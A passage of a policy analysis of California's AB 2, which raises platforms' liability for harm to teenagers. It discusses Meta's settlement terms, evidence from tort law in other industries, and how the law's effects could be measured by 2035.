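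Companies have less reason to remove lawful posts, because Section 230 already blocks most claims over what users write. Tech Oversight California similarly described autoplay and notifications as business decisions rather than content. But a cautious company may not trust the courts to distinguish business decisions from content, and could find it simpler to stop recommending anything about self-harm to teenagers, including posts by people who have recovered from it.

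Some features are both useful and risky. Friend suggestions can introduce a lonely gay teenager to others nearby, or a child to a predator. Of these users, a jury will hear only from the child who was hurt, whose lawyers have every reason to argue that the feature was carelessly designed. A company may therefore drop the feature even when a safer version would have served teenagers better.

### What companies have changed so far

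The largest recent changes came from Meta's settlement with the states, not from a damages award. Meta (2026) announced that teenagers in the participating states would by default get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, a block on most use between midnight and 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours. Turning off autoplay and using a feed without personalized recommendations are optional unless a parent requires them.

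Meta gave up some hours of use but kept its recommendation system on by default, as the comparison of costs would predict. Josh Golin of the nonprofit Fairplay was disappointed by that default, according to ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, compared the daily limit to allowing teenagers two hours of cigarettes. He preferred the age-checking rules because they include measurable goals and independent tests.

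It is hard to say how much private suits contributed. Families had been suing for about four years, and Meta had lost the K.G.M. case five months earlier, but the $6 million in damages was small compared with the penalties the states were seeking. Governments elsewhere were also acting. Australia had banned accounts for younger teenagers, and the European Commission had preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about addictive design, according to e-Enfance's *Meta forced to strengthen protection for teenagers in the United States*.

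Tech Oversight California argued that companies know how to protect children and will do it when forced, as shown by changes they had made overseas. That inference is reasonable, but the changes are better evidence for regulation than for AB 2, which does not require any changes.

Private damages may have the advantage of applying to competing platforms at the same time. Meta said that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, and it made stricter limits conditional on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures. AB 2 covers all three, unless YouTube persuades a court that it is not social media. A company that makes its app safer may still lose some users to its rivals, but under AB 2 those rivals face higher damages if their negligence injures children.

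### Does liability improve safety in other industries?

Studies of other industries suggest that liability sometimes improves safety, though not reliably. Some of the better evidence comes from hospitals, because several states limited damages for patients' pain and suffering in the mid-2000s while others did not. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that patient safety gradually worsened in five states after they limited these damages. This suggests that hospitals and doctors had been taking more care when they faced higher damages, even though insurers paid much of the cost.

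Evidence from small aircraft suggests that liability can instead lead to more accidents. A 1994 federal law ended most suits against a manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that planes had fewer accidents after passing that age, apparently because their owners and pilots became more careful. Parents might similarly supervise their children less if they expected platforms to pay for injuries, but it seems doubtful that many parents think this way about a child's depression.

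In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that lawsuits add little to the safety of widely sold products because regulators and customers already put pressure on manufacturers. They reviewed studies of aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found no good evidence that liability had reduced accidents. That pressure is weaker for social media, where parents have nothing like crash-test ratings to compare two feeds. Liability may therefore improve safety more for social media than it did for cars, although none of these studies tested a product whose alleged harm is mostly psychological.

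### What could be known by 2035?

The Legislature will have to decide by the end of 2034 whether to extend AB 2, and it may have few verdicts to consider. If new suits take as long as K.G.M.'s, the first judgments under the law will come around 2031. Changes to the platforms should be visible sooner.

Records of what the apps do would be a better test of the law's effect than teenagers' overall rates of depression, because too many other things affect those rates. Useful records would include how many notifications the apps send to children at night, how often autoplay is on by default, and how long children keep scrolling after midnight. Under its settlement, Meta must pass annual independent audits for five years and share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. Researchers would need comparable data from TikTok, Snap and YouTube to learn whether companies had changed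 more than Meta's agreement required.

They would also have to separate AB 2's effects from those of the other child-safety laws that Newsom signed on the same day. They could compare Californians aged 16 and 17 with teenagers of the same age elsewhere, since AB 2 protects Californians of that age but the new ban on addictive features does not. That comparison would be imperfect because California also has an older law on feeds that covers all minors. It would also miss the effect of any change that a company makes for the whole country because of Californian suits.

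Meta's settlement may provide a better test. Its commitments to a daily limit and a night-time block last only five years unless its competitors join, so they could expire around 2031. AB 2 remains in force until 2035. If Meta then kept the protections for Californian teenagers but dropped them in other states, higher damages would be a likely reason. If it dropped them everywhere, AB 2 would not have been enough to preserve even these fairly modest protections.

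Researchers should also count teenagers who leave or lose access. If night-time scrolling fell because platforms had closed teenagers' accounts, the opponents' prediction would have come true, even though the figures for harmful use would have improved.
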